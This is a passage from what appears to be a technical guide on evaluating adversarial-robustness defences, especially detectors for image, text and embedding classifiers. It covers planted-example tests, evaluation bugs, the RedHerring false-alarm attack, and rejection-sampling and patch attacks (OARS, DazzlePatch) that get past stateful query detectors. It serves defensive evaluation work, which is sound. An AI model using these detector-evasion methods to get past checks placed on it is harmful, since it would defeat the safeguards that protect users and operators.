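| 99.9% | 1% | 2,995 |

Repeating an attack and using the detector to pick out any success could make these tests misleading, as ML-LOO illustrates. The original attack on ML-LOO had a 26% chance of success per image on the regular test and a 63% chance on the inverted test. If these chances were the same for every image and attempts were independent, ten attempts would score $1 - 0.74^{10}$, or 95%, on the regular test and nearly 100% on the inverted test. Against the real defence, the original attack succeeded about 1% of the time,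 so ten attempts would succeed about 10% of the time. The evaluator would report that the attack passed both tests and that robust accuracy was 90%, when the true robust accuracy was below 12%.

In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because some images are harder than others, so the filtered attack might fall short of the pass mark. But many attacks do filter their results, by restarting from several random points and keeping the best one. An attack also filters if it checks the detector after every step and keeps the first success, which is good practice. Over 80 steps it has up to 80 candidates, although neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

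If an attack passes both tests, a reviewer should therefore ask how many candidates it checked and whether the detector influenced how it generated them. It also helps to compare how often the detector flags candidates in the test and in the real defence. If it flags 50% in the test and 99% in the defence, filtering candidates with the detector may work in the test but be almost useless against the defence.

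### Detector-aware attacks that fail one test

Failing one of the tests doesn't show that an attack is oblivious to the detector, because evading a detector can be much easier or harder than setting it off.

Some detectors convert an internal score $z$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If an image starts at $z = -20$, the probability and its gradient are both about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. In the inverted test, an attack that follows the gradient of $L - \lambda g$, where $g$ is that probability, may never set off the detector because the detector term contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The same attack can work well in the regular test, where the image starts unflagged and only has to stay that way or drop back below the threshold after slightly exceeding it. The attack then passes the regular test and fails the inverted one, as an oblivious attack might. Using $z$ instead of the probability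 in the loss would probably fix this.

Some attacks are hard to reverse. Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on the dropout detector averages the ordinary attack loss over several copies of the network, each with some units switched off. That loss doesn't include the detector's score, so there is no detector term to negate, and the attack would run the same way in both tests.

To reverse Carlini and Wagner's attack, the tester would have to write a new loss that makes the networks disagree. If the reversed attack failed, the new loss might be at fault rather than the original attack. Evaluators should describe how they reversed an attack like this one, because the result of the inverted test depends on the reversed version as much as on the original.

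### What it means to pass both tests

An attack that passes both tests can find a planted example whether or not the detector flags it. If plain PGD fails at least one of the tests at the same settings, passing both is also good evidence that the attack's results depend on the detector. It's weaker evidence that the detector guides the search, because an attack that only uses the detector to filter its results can pass too.

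Zimmermann and colleagues say that an adequate attack must pass both tests. The exceptions above suggest a slightly weaker rule. An attack that fails the regular test shouldn't be used to claim robustness, because it can miss the kind of example that the claim rules out. If it fails only the inverted test, it is suspect until the evaluator explains the failure.

### Results for three detectors

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the tests on three published detection defences: ML-LOO, the honeypot detector and the noise-based detector of Roth and colleagues. For each defence, they tested the original attack and a stronger one. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, they marked each attack as a pass or a fail.

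| Detector | Original attack | Stronger attack | What the stronger attack achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Fail | Pass | Evaded a detector with a claimed detection rate of 71.4% |
| Honeypot | Fail | Fail | Raised attack success from 2% to 100% |
| ML-LOO | Fail | Pass | Reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12% |

All three original attacks failed the tests, and all three defences were far weaker than reported. This is encouraging evidence for the tests, but three is a small sample, and Zimmermann and colleagues already knew that stronger attacks had broken two of the defences. ML-LOO is better evidence because nobody had independently re-evaluated it before. The low scores came with a specific diagnosis, and an attack based on it broke the defence.

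The honeypot result is harder to interpret. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack broke the defence but scored below 95% on the tests, which Zimmermann and colleagues take as a hint that a stronger attack exists. But at a 5% false positive rate the attack already succeeded on every image, so a stronger one could improve on it only under stricter conditions, such as a smaller budget or a higher false positive rate. The low score may instead mean that the planted examples were harder to find than the real ones, or that the attack is good at evading the honeypot detector but poor at setting it off.

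For detection defences, the chart of results shows only the lower of the two test scores. That is enough to decide whether an attack passed both tests, but not to distinguish an attack that can't evade the detector from one that can't set it off. Evaluators should report both scores, as Zimmermann and colleagues do in the text for the original attack on ML-LOO.

### An error that exchanges the planted points

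A mistake in the printed pseudocode plants flagged points in the regular test. The inverted test calls the same routine with the detector negated, so it plants unflagged points. An implementation that follows the pseudocode literally therefore swaps the two tests' planted points.

The consequences depend on how the tester defines success. If the tester applies the same reversed rule to success, the two tests have swapped names, so running both still works but the scores are mislabeled. If the tester gives the attack the correct goal, the planted example doesn't count as a success in either test, so a failure wouldn't be evidence against the attack.

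Swapping the names of the two scores wouldn't change the conclusion about ML-LOO, because the scores would still add up to 89% and the lower one would still be 26%. It would change only the estimate of how often the detector fired, from 71% to 29%.

The printed call to the inverted test also leaves out the number of reference points, so the pseudocode needs correcting before it will run.

### Attackers who want to set off the detector

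In the inverted test, setting off the detector is only a way to learn about the attack. The attacker in *RedHerring Attack*, by contrast, wants the detector to raise alarms, but needs the classifier to stay correct so that the alarms look false.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | Goal of an ordinary attack and of the regular test | Goal of the inverted test |
| Classifier right | No visible problem | Goal of RedHerring |

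In this scenario, a website screens posts with a classifier and then a detector, and sends flagged posts to a human moderator. If moderators keep finding that the classifier was right, they waste time and may stop trusting the detector, or the company may switch it off. The attacker can submit texts and see the labels and confidence scores from both models, but not their internal workings.

The attack finds the word whose removal most reduces the classifier's confidence, then uses a language model to suggest words to insert next to that word. It inserts the first suggestion that sets off the detector without changing the classifier's label. If none does, it inserts the suggestion that moves the detector's score most and continues with the next word. The attack is detector-aware because it uses the detector's output to choose which words to insert.

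*RedHerring Attack* reports tests on three detectors:

- WDR removes each word in turn and looks for unusual changes in the classifier's scores.
- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence drops.
- UAPAD adds a fixed perturbation that tends to fool the classifier, and checks whether the label changes.

Each detector's accuracy is the share of texts that it leaves unflagged, since none of these texts is meant to fool the classifier. The attack reduced this accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points for WDR, 62 for FGWS and 39 for UAPAD across several classifiers and four datasets. The classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points, probably because the attack rejects any word that would make the classifier fail.

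These figures are changes from a baseline that already included false alarms. In the case where FGWS flagged 685 of 1,000 news texts (68.5%), it had flagged about 18% before the attack. The paper's table of false positive rates lists this case as 50.4%, which is the increase in percentage points, not the rate under attack.

Requiring the attack to keep the classifier's predictions correct barely weakens it. Without that requirement, the accuracy of FGWS on the news texts fell by 49.8 points instead of 48.4. The classifiers' accuracy also fell by 5 points instead of rising by almost 3, so some of the alarms were no longer false.

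A small human study supports the idea that such alarms undermine trust. Three annotators saw each text with the classifier's and the detector's labels and judged whether an attack was under way. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unmodified texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 41% of RedHerring texts. The study used only 40 texts of each kind, and the annotators agreed with one another only moderately. They also judged texts one at a time, so the study doesn't show how moderators would respond after weeks of false alarms.

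Passing the inverted test doesn't show whether a defence is vulnerable to RedHerring, because the attack in that test has to fool a modified classifier with different classes. To test for deliberate false alarms, an evaluator should return to the original classifier, keep the reversed detector term, and change the other half of the loss so that the attack preserves the correct label. The attack succeeds if it finds an input within the budget that the classifier labels correctly and the detector flags. The evaluator should compare the attack's success rate with the detector's ordinary false positive rate.

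Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped only a little, raising its accuracy against a new round of the attack from 3–11% to 12–16%, depending on the classifier. A simpler defence did much better. Ordinary attacks tend to leave the classifier unsure, while RedHerring leaves it confident, so the defence in effect ignores an alarm if the classifier's confidence is above a cut-off. A cut-off of about 0.9 raised the accuracy of FGWS on RedHerring news texts from 35% to 83%, but lowered its detection of an ordinary attack from 97% to 89%.

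But the ordinary attack in that comparison was oblivious. It picks synonyms that lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer, and is not meant to make the classifier confident in a wrong one. An attacker who knew about the cut-off could keep changing the text until the classifier was more than 90% confident in the wrong label, and the system would then ignore the detector. So the 89% figure is not evidence that the defence can withstand an attack designed for it.

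## What the planted-example tests miss, and further checks

Zimmermann and colleagues ran their tests on the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, three of which use a detector. All thirteen evaluations had overestimated robustness, and eleven failed the tests. For each defence, they also ran the tests on a stronger attack that had substantially lowered its robust accuracy.

| Original evaluation | Stronger attack | Defences |
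|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Seven, including ML-LOO, the detector of Roth and colleagues, and a defence by Sarkar and colleagues |
| Fail | Fail | Four: Mustafa and colleagues, Pang and colleagues (one of their two defences), Zhang and Xu, and the honeypot detector |
| Pass | Pass | Two: Sen and colleagues, and Zhang and Wang |

### A bug behind a score of 4%

Other researchers had already broken eleven of the thirteen defences. The exceptions were ML-LOO and the defence by Sarkar and colleagues, which has no detector. Sarkar and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 60.15%, but their attack found the planted example only 4% of the time.

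Zimmermann and colleagues looked for the cause in the code. The network uses batch normalisation, which rescales its internal features by their average and spread. After training, the network should use fixed values for these, saved during training, but in this evaluation they weren't frozen, so the network's behaviour changed while the attack searched for adversarial examples. Freezing the values and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and cut robust accuracy to at most 1%. Zimmermann and colleagues made both changes together, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from fixing the bug.

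### Two flawed evaluations that passed

Sen and colleagues' attack worked, but their evaluation used it incorrectly, pushing each image away from the class the network predicted rather than from its true class. When the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. If a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 unmodified images and the attack corrects 60 of them, the measured robust accuracy is 6 percentage points too high.

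The planted-example test can't catch this error because the modified classifier labels every starting image correctly, so the predicted class is always the true class. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the error to an integration bug in software, where a correct function receives the wrong input. Because the test examines how well the attack searches, it can miss mistakes elsewhere in the evaluation, such as a detector threshold chosen after the attack or a success count that includes flagged images.

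Zhang and Wang's evaluation passed because the test was too easy, as the random attack's high success rate showed. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that many more inner points would have made the test hard enough to expose the weak attack. "Inconclusive" describes this result better than "pass".

### Four attacks that broke a defence but failed the test

Four of the stronger attacks also failed, although each did better than the original attack. For two of the four, there is independent evidence that the test was right and a better attack was possible:

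- The stronger attack on Mustafa and colleagues' defence was AutoPGD, a standard attack. FAB, another standard attack, passed the test and did better against the defence.
- The researchers who broke Pang and colleagues' defence had themselves noted that their attack could be improved.

The stronger attack on Zhang and Xu's defence was also a standard attack that nobody had adapted to the defence, so a better one may exist. The honeypot result is the most likely to be a false alarm, because that attack already succeeded on every image at the usual settings.

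### What the record doesn't show

Eleven out of thirteen is a detection rate of 85%. The thirteen weren't a random sample of flawed evaluations, since most were defences that researchers had already broken. Even with a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 98%.

The record also provides little evidence of how often a sound evaluation would fail, because every original evaluation was flawed. The closest substitutes are the thirteen stronger attacks, four of which failed. If all thirteen were sound, the false alarm rate would be 31%, but at least two probably weren't.

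If the false alarm rate really were 31%, which is a pessimistic assumption, and 80 of 100 evaluations were flawed, the test would fail 68 of the flawed ones and 6 of the 20 sound ones, so 92% of failures would be correct. It would pass 26 evaluations, but 12 of those would be flawed. If only 20 of the 100 were flawed, 40% of the failures would be correct. The reliability of a result therefore depends on how common flawed evaluations are.

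An evaluator therefore needs other checks, preferably ones that can catch different mistakes. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* contains several. Carlini and colleagues warn against following it mechanically, because an ineffective defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all.

### Giving the attack an unlimited budget

With no limit on the changes, every attack should eventually succeed on every image, because the attacker could replace the image with one of another class. If an attack still fails, the attack is faulty.

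If the L∞ budget covers the full pixel range, an attack on a classifier with a detector should reach 100% joint success, because the attacker can substitute an ordinary image that the detector accepts and the classifier assigns to a wrong class. Carlini and colleagues note that when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. A detector might flag solid grey images, though, so testing a system with a detector requires the full range.

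To run the check, the evaluator sets the budget to the full range and keeps the attack's loss, but may have to increase the step size. An attack that takes 80 steps of 2/255 can change a pixel value by at most 160/255, so it might fail only because its steps are too small. If it still fails with larger steps, the gradients may be useless or the detector term may be trapping the search.

Passing a planted-example test is weak evidence that an attack can find adversarial examples within 8/255. An attack that starts from an ordinary image of another class passes immediately, even if it is very bad at finding them.

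### Checking that a larger budget helps

Any image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so a larger budget can't remove any adversarial examples. The evaluator runs the attack at several budgets, including zero, and plots the joint success rate. If the rate falls as the budget grows, the attack is missing examples at the larger budget that it could find at a smaller one.

This can easily happen with a detector. A fixed weight λ may work at a small budget, but at a larger one the attack may keep increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer while making the image easier to detect. Joint success would then fall because of a flaw in the attack, even though the detector would appear to be better at catching large changes.

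The check is most useful when applied image by image. It would have caught Sen and colleagues' error, because a misclassified image that goes unflagged at a budget of zero already counts as a success and can't become a failure at 8/255. The check needs the raw results. Keeping the best result over all smaller budgets is fine for reporting robust accuracy, but it hides the flaw by producing a curve that never falls. Small falls in the overall success rate may just be sampling error if the attack is random or the evaluator uses different images for each budget.

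Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, describes a case in which the published numbers alone were enough to raise suspicion. Sabre, a defence that processes an input before classifying it, had appeared at a leading security conference. Its accuracy was about 92.66% at a budget of 0.5, where guessing should be the best possible. On a set of speech recordings, attacks made it more accurate:

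| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.57% |
| Single gradient step | 91.21% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 95.40% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 95.68% |

GPT-4 identified both anomalies when Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist and screenshots of the paper. One line of code caused them by replacing the gradient of the processing step with a crude approximation, although the real gradient was usable. Without that line, Sabre's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a perturbation size of 8/255. An evaluator should therefore test whether a component's own gradient works before replacing it.

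Sabre's makers released three more versions, and Carlini broke each of them with a small change to the code. Against the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, but when Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, accuracy fell to 4%.

Budgets measured by different distances can also be compared if one contains the other. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so an L2 budget of 3.0 includes every change allowed at 8/255. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's experiments, 57% of the successful PGD examples at 8/255 got past their detector, compared with 96% for an attack with an L2 budget of 3.0. The results were nearly the same on SVHN, whose house-number images are the same size as CIFAR-10's images.

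On STL-10, the L2 attack did worse than the L∞ attack, with 38% against 51%. This doesn't reveal a flaw, because the L2 budget no longer allows every change that the L∞ budget does. STL-10 images measure 96 by 96 pixels, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 5.2, which exceeds the L2 budget.

### Comparing the attack with random noise

An attack should do better than random noise of the same size. For each image, the evaluator draws random changes within the budget and counts the noise as successful if any of them fools the classifier without being flagged by the detector. This check uses the real defence, unlike the random attack success rate, which measures how difficult a planted-example test is.

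Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random noise samples on each of about a hundred images. If noise succeeds on any image where the attack fails, the attack can be improved, even if it succeeds much more often than noise overall. Gradients that point in unhelpful directions are a common cause of such failures.

However, an attack can beat random noise and still be weak, because in thousands of dimensions even a poor gradient attack usually finds more adversarial examples than random sampling does. Finding none with random noise doesn't show that a defence is robust either. If one change in a billion makes the defence fail, a million random samples have less than a 0.1% chance of including one.

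Noise can also help measure what an attacker gains from knowing about the detector. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) studies tampering with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent documents in some search systems. The attacker has no classifier to fool, so they only have to make altered embeddings look normal. The study runs attacks against two anomaly detectors and compares the results with those of random noise under the same L2 limit. The table gives each detector's AUC. Values below 0.5 mean that the altered embeddings look more normal than untouched ones.

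| L2 limit | Isolation Forest: noise | Isolation Forest: attack | One-Class SVM: noise | One-Class SVM: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, Isolation Forest recognised neither the attack nor noise of the same size, so knowing about the detector made little difference. Without the noise columns, the AUC of 0.40 might seem to show that the attack had evaded the detector. At a limit of 0.50, knowing about the detector made a large difference for both detectors.

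Changes made under the same limit can still differ in kind or size. At 0.50, embeddings with added noise had a cosine similarity of 0.894 to the originals, while those changed by the attack on the One-Class SVM had a similarity of 0.999. The attack must have used only a small part of its budget or mainly changed the embeddings' length, which cosine similarity ignores. A stricter control would match the noise to the actual size of each change and also test changing only the length.

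### Removing the detector from the attack

If an attack benefits from using the detector, it should do worse against the detector when the evaluator removes the detector term and changes nothing else. This suggested check extends published advice but is not an established test. Carlini and colleagues recommend verifying that adaptive attacks outperform all others. They also recommend removing parts of a defence to see what each contributes, and evaluators can do the same with parts of an attack. Studies that try several values of λ, as *TriScore* did, already have the necessary results if one of those values is zero.

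Many attacks use the detector in two places, the loss and the choice of which candidate to return. Removing it from only the loss leaves an attack that still filters its results. Three runs on the same images, with the same starting points and number of steps, can separate the two effects. These results are made up:

| Run | Detector in the loss | Detector in the choice of result | Joint success |
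|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | Yes | Yes | 48% |
| Filtering only | No | Yes | 15% |
| Oblivious attack | No | No | 12% |

Filtering adds 3 percentage points and guiding the search adds 33. If filtering alone had reached 47%, the detector term would have contributed almost nothing, even if the full attack had passed both planted-example tests.

If the two attacks' success rates differ only slightly, the evaluator should compare them image by image. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the full attack succeeds on 60 where the oblivious attack fails, and the oblivious attack succeeds on 30 where the full attack fails. If the attacks were equally good, each would account for about 45 of those 90 images, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 60 is unlikely to be chance. But the 30 images on which only the oblivious attack succeeded show that the full attack misses some adversarial examples.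 The evaluator should therefore count an image as vulnerable if either attack succeeds on it.

The comparison can mislead in several ways:

- If the oblivious attack already succeeds on nearly every image, there is little room for improvement. The defence has failed anyway.
- If the full attack does worse than the oblivious one, λ may be too high.
- Some attacks have no detector term to remove. For feature matching, the evaluator can replace the matching loss with an ordinary classification loss.
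- A fall in the detection rate doesn't prove that the attack has improved, because the attack may have become less harmful.

*SpaNN* gives an example of the last problem. As the attack put more weight on evading the detector, the damage done by the adversarial patches fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. The attack also lowered the detection rate of another method, ObjectSeeker, whose masking procedure doesn't depend on what the patch looks like. ObjectSeeker's detection rate depends on how much harm the patch does, so it detects weaker patches less often. The evaluator should compare joint success, which falls if the attack no longer fools the model.

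### Six indicators of attack failure

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues monitor the attack while it runs. They define six indicators, each linked to a likely problem and a fix.

| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | Use a smooth stand-in |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by at least 10% on average | Average over random draws |
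| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the model under attack but not the full defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

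Transfer failure is the indicator most relevant to detectors. An oblivious attack triggers it whenever an image fools the classifier but not the detector. This warning is easy to get because it needs no modified model. But it doesn't show whether a detector-aware attack uses a good loss, because such an attack already runs on the full defence.

Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the four most popular attack libraries, whose PGD implementations returned the last image even if an earlier one had succeeded. An evaluator using an old version of one of these libraries should check for this.

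"Indicators of Attack Failure" repeated the original evaluations of seven defences and used its indicators to repair the attacks. Two of the seven were detectors. The first, by Hu and colleagues, counts attack steps and measures sensitivity to noise, but the paper tested only one part of it. The second, Deep Neural Rejection, adds a class for adversarial images.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, repaired attack | Main problem |
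|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Gradients vanished |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% | Gradients were very noisy |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 0% | Gradients changed with each prediction |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | The attack took only 10 steps |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | The attack ignored the compression |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 77% | 1% | Steps were too few and gradients tiny |
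| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 3% | The attack hadn't converged and sometimes got stuck in the extra class |

An evaluation of a detector can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the attack uses the detector. Doubling the steps from 50 to 100 and restoring PGD's usual gradient scaling were enough to break Hu and colleagues' detector. The choice of loss also mattered. The automated attack AutoPGD left 3% robust accuracy with one standard loss and 68% with another.

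Pintor and colleagues also included two evaluations that they considered sound, one of an undefended network and one of a network trained on adversarial examples. No indicator fired for either. This is useful evidence about false alarms, but it covers only two cases.

Their results for six more classifiers with published robustness claims are harder to interpret. The unlimited attack failed on some images for all six, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. But they tried the attack on only ten images per model and reported a problem if it failed on any of them, so an attack that fails on 10% of images would be reported 65% of the time.

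For five of the models, the unlimited attack failed on two to five of the ten images. That is too often to dismiss, but no repaired attack showed that robust accuracy at 8/255 was lower than reported. An attack may work well near the original image even if it gets stuck farther away. For the sixth model, by Stutz and colleagues, the unlimited attack failed on all ten images, and the ordinary attack left robust accuracy at 90%. Both results suggest that the attack was unsuitable for that model.

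Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting the loss along two directions around an image, one towards an adversarial example and one at random. For the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, the surface was covered in spikes. It became much smoother when they fixed the defence's random numbers, but still had a misleading dip. For a detector, plotting the classifier's loss and the detector's score separately would help show which one is blocking the search.

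*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) assesses the quality of attack software with AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. An evaluator can use the ranking to choose a good starting point, but a high rank doesn't mean that the attack suits a particular detector.

### When a standard attack pursues the wrong goal

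An attack can have useful gradients, run for thousands of steps and still fail because it optimises the wrong objective. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found this in defences that give every real class a dummy partner, so a network with ten classes has twenty outputs. Training teaches the network to classify adversarial versions of a "cat" image as "dummy cat". The system then converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so it returns the right answer without rejecting anything.

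Let $z_y$ be the score of the true class and $z_{y+K}$ the score of its dummy, where $K$ is the number of real classes. Standard attacks try to make

$$z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i$$

negative. They can do this by raising the dummy's score, which doesn't change the system's answer. The attack has to make a different quantity negative:

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i.$$

Suppose an attack on a cat image ends with scores of 1 for "cat", 6 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog", the highest-scoring of the other classes. The first quantity is 1 − 6 = −5, so the attack has reached its goal. The second is 6 − 2 = 4, so the system still returns "cat".

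Yu and colleagues' attack pushes down both scores and gives more weight to the higher one. The weight on the true class is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}},$$

and the dummy gets $1-\alpha$. With $c = 2$, close to the best value in one of their experiments, a dummy that leads by 1 gets 88% of the weight. The attack can therefore concentrate on the dummy without completely ignoring the true class.

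They tested three versions of the defence at 8/255. The table compares AutoAttack, which used 4,900 steps, with a 1,000-step version of their attack.

| Dataset | Version | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| | MART | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| | Consistency-AT | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| | MART | 27.44% | 17.33% |
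| | Consistency-AT | 25.66% | 14.21% |

Against the first version on CIFAR-10, their attack did better after three steps than AutoAttack did by the end. Running the standard attack for more steps would have helped less than giving it the right goal.

Several of the usual warning signs might not have revealed this problem. A robust accuracy of 58.61% is plausible, since the best classifiers score higher, and AutoAttack was stronger than plain PGD, as it should be. The transfer-failure indicator could have revealed the problem if the evaluator had compared the network's raw output with the system's final answer. The raw output would be "dummy cat", which counts as an error, while the final answer would still be "cat".

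In its standard form, the planted-example test would probably miss the problem, because it replaces the readout and so removes the dummy classes. A standard attack could then pass the test even though the dummy classes defeat it on the real model. To keep the dummy classes, the tester would have to build a readout with four outputs (two classes and a dummy for each) and train it to assign some perturbed images near the original to the first class's dummy. The planted example would have to belong to the second class or its dummy.

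## Detectors that watch a series of queries

A stateful detector stores the inputs people submit and flags any that are too similar to earlier ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first such detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It kept a history for each account and banned accounts whose queries were too alike.

Stateful detectors are aimed at black-box attackers, who can submit inputs and see the outputs but can't compute gradients. These attackers have to estimate the gradient by trial. The NES attack, for example, adds random noise $u_i$ of size σ to the current image $n$ times and records the loss each time:

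$$\nabla L \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i.$$

With a small σ the estimate is accurate, but the $n$ queries are nearly identical images. Attackers who have the model's parameters, or a good copy, can do this work on their own computers and submit only the finished image, so a stateful detector has no earlier queries from the attack to compare it with.

### How Blacklight and PIHA compare queries

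Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, reduce each image to a short fingerprint. For a CIFAR-10 image, the detector works as follows:

1. Round the pixel values to coarse steps of 50, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Put the 3,072 values in a row and slide a window of 20 values along it, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. Combine each window with a secret number and hash it, which turns it into a random-looking number that nobody can easily reverse.
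4. Sort the hashes and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the image if more than 25 of them match any one stored fingerprint.

Near-copies of an image share most of their windows and therefore most of their fingerprints, while unrelated images share almost none. The system stores fingerprints from all accounts together, so opening a new account doesn't help the attacker. It rejects flagged queries and clears the stored fingerprints about once a day.

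PIHA computes a hash based on what an image looks like. It filters out fine detail, converts the colours to another format and records patterns of local contrast in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*). It flags an image whose hash is too close to a stored one.

Li and colleagues tested the Blacklight detector on five attacks and four datasets. It detected every attack, usually within seven queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged over 95% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary attack, where it flagged 62–95%. The share of queries flagged matters more than whether an attack is detected once, because an attacker can continue after a rejection. In the same tests on CIFAR-10, Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector also caught the attacks but flagged fewer than 2% of the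 queries, and 78–100% of the attackers who continued after rejections succeeded.

### Using rejections as information

An attacker can learn something from each rejection about how similar two queries may be. Feng and colleagues used this in an attack strategy called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), which they added to six existing attacks. The attack first runs a binary search for the smallest noise or step size that the detector mostly accepts. Then, whenever the detector rejects a query, the attack draws a replacement from the same distribution. The detector stays on throughout, so the probing queries count towards the attacker's total.

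The table gives success rates on 100 images, before and after adding OARS, with a limit of 100,000 queries.

| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | PIHA, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | PIHA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% → 99% | 0% → 83% | 0% → 100% | 14% → 92% |
| Square | 0% → 93% | 29% → 99% | 0% → 84% | 28% → 87% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% → 82% | 0% → 76% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 91% |
| QEBA | 0% → 98% | 0% → 95% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 96% |
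| SurFree | 0% → 81% | 0% → 67% | 0% → 93% | 0% → 100% |
| Boundary | 0% → 98% | 0% → 90% | 0% → 38% | 0% → 46% |

Feng and colleagues also ran a version that replaced rejected queries but skipped the binary search. This version only filters the attack's queries, whereas the full version uses the detector to guide them. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, SurFree's success rate with filtering alone was 79%, almost as high as with the full version, but NES's was still 0%.

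Making Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of such detectors, so tuning can't fully remove the trade-off between detection and false positives.

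### AdvQDet and its re-evaluation

In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the hash with a neural network. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder so that altered copies of one picture get similar features, even when an attacker chose the alterations. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the system returns the stored query's answer instead of rejecting the new query.

In their tests, attacks with OARS got past Blacklight and PIHA 37–100% of the time and never got past AdvQDet. The results also show that early detection alone isn't much of a defence. Blacklight first flagged the OARS version of HopSkipJump after about seven queries on CIFAR-10, yet the attack succeeded on every image.

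Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the encoder, but for these they reported similarity scores over the first 50 queries, not success rates. They counted an attack as detected if the detector fired once, which it did within five queries.

*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) re-examined AdvQDet, QPA and GWAD, three detectors against which OARS had a reported success rate of 0%. QPA links similar queries into graphs and classifies the graphs. GWAD looks at how each query differs from the one before. The table gives results for a single run with a budget of 0.05 in L∞ distance, although the paper doesn't state the budget for the OARS rows.

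| Detector | Attack | Success | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | Ordinary Square | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| QPA | Ordinary Square | 32.5% | 98.1% |
| QPA | Square with OARS | 4.0% | 92.3% |
| AdvQDet | Square with OARS | 0% | 99.6% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 21.0% | 40.6% |

An attack that did not take GWAD into account defeated it. QPA did much better against OARS, a detector-aware attack, than against the ordinary attack, so testing it only with OARS would have made it look stronger than it is.

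DazzlePatch is Ali and colleagues' attack on AdvQDet and QPA. Each query places the centre of the target image inside the border of a different photograph, and the attack restores the original border at the end. Its success rate against AdvQDet rose to 39% after ten runs with different random starts. It reached 75.5% after 22 runs, but by then they had raised the perturbation budget to 0.09.

Some of DazzlePatch's 39% success rate doesn't come from evading the detector. A stateful detector can't stop an attack that succeeds on its first query, and each restart gives the attacker another first query if the store of past queries has been emptied. AdvQDet flagged a version of the Square attack 99.7% of the time, but that attack still reached a 24.5% success rate after ten runs at 0.05. The 14.5-point difference between the two success rates is a better measure of what evading the detector added.

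AdvQDet's 0% was also reported without a false positive rate. Ali and colleagues tested it on German traffic signs, at the threshold Wang and colleagues used for that dataset, and found that it flagged 32% of 30 km/h signs and 73% of 80 km/h signs for resembling a different sign. The system then returns the stored answer, so an honest user could get the wrong speed limit.

### Would an adaptive attack need too much noise?

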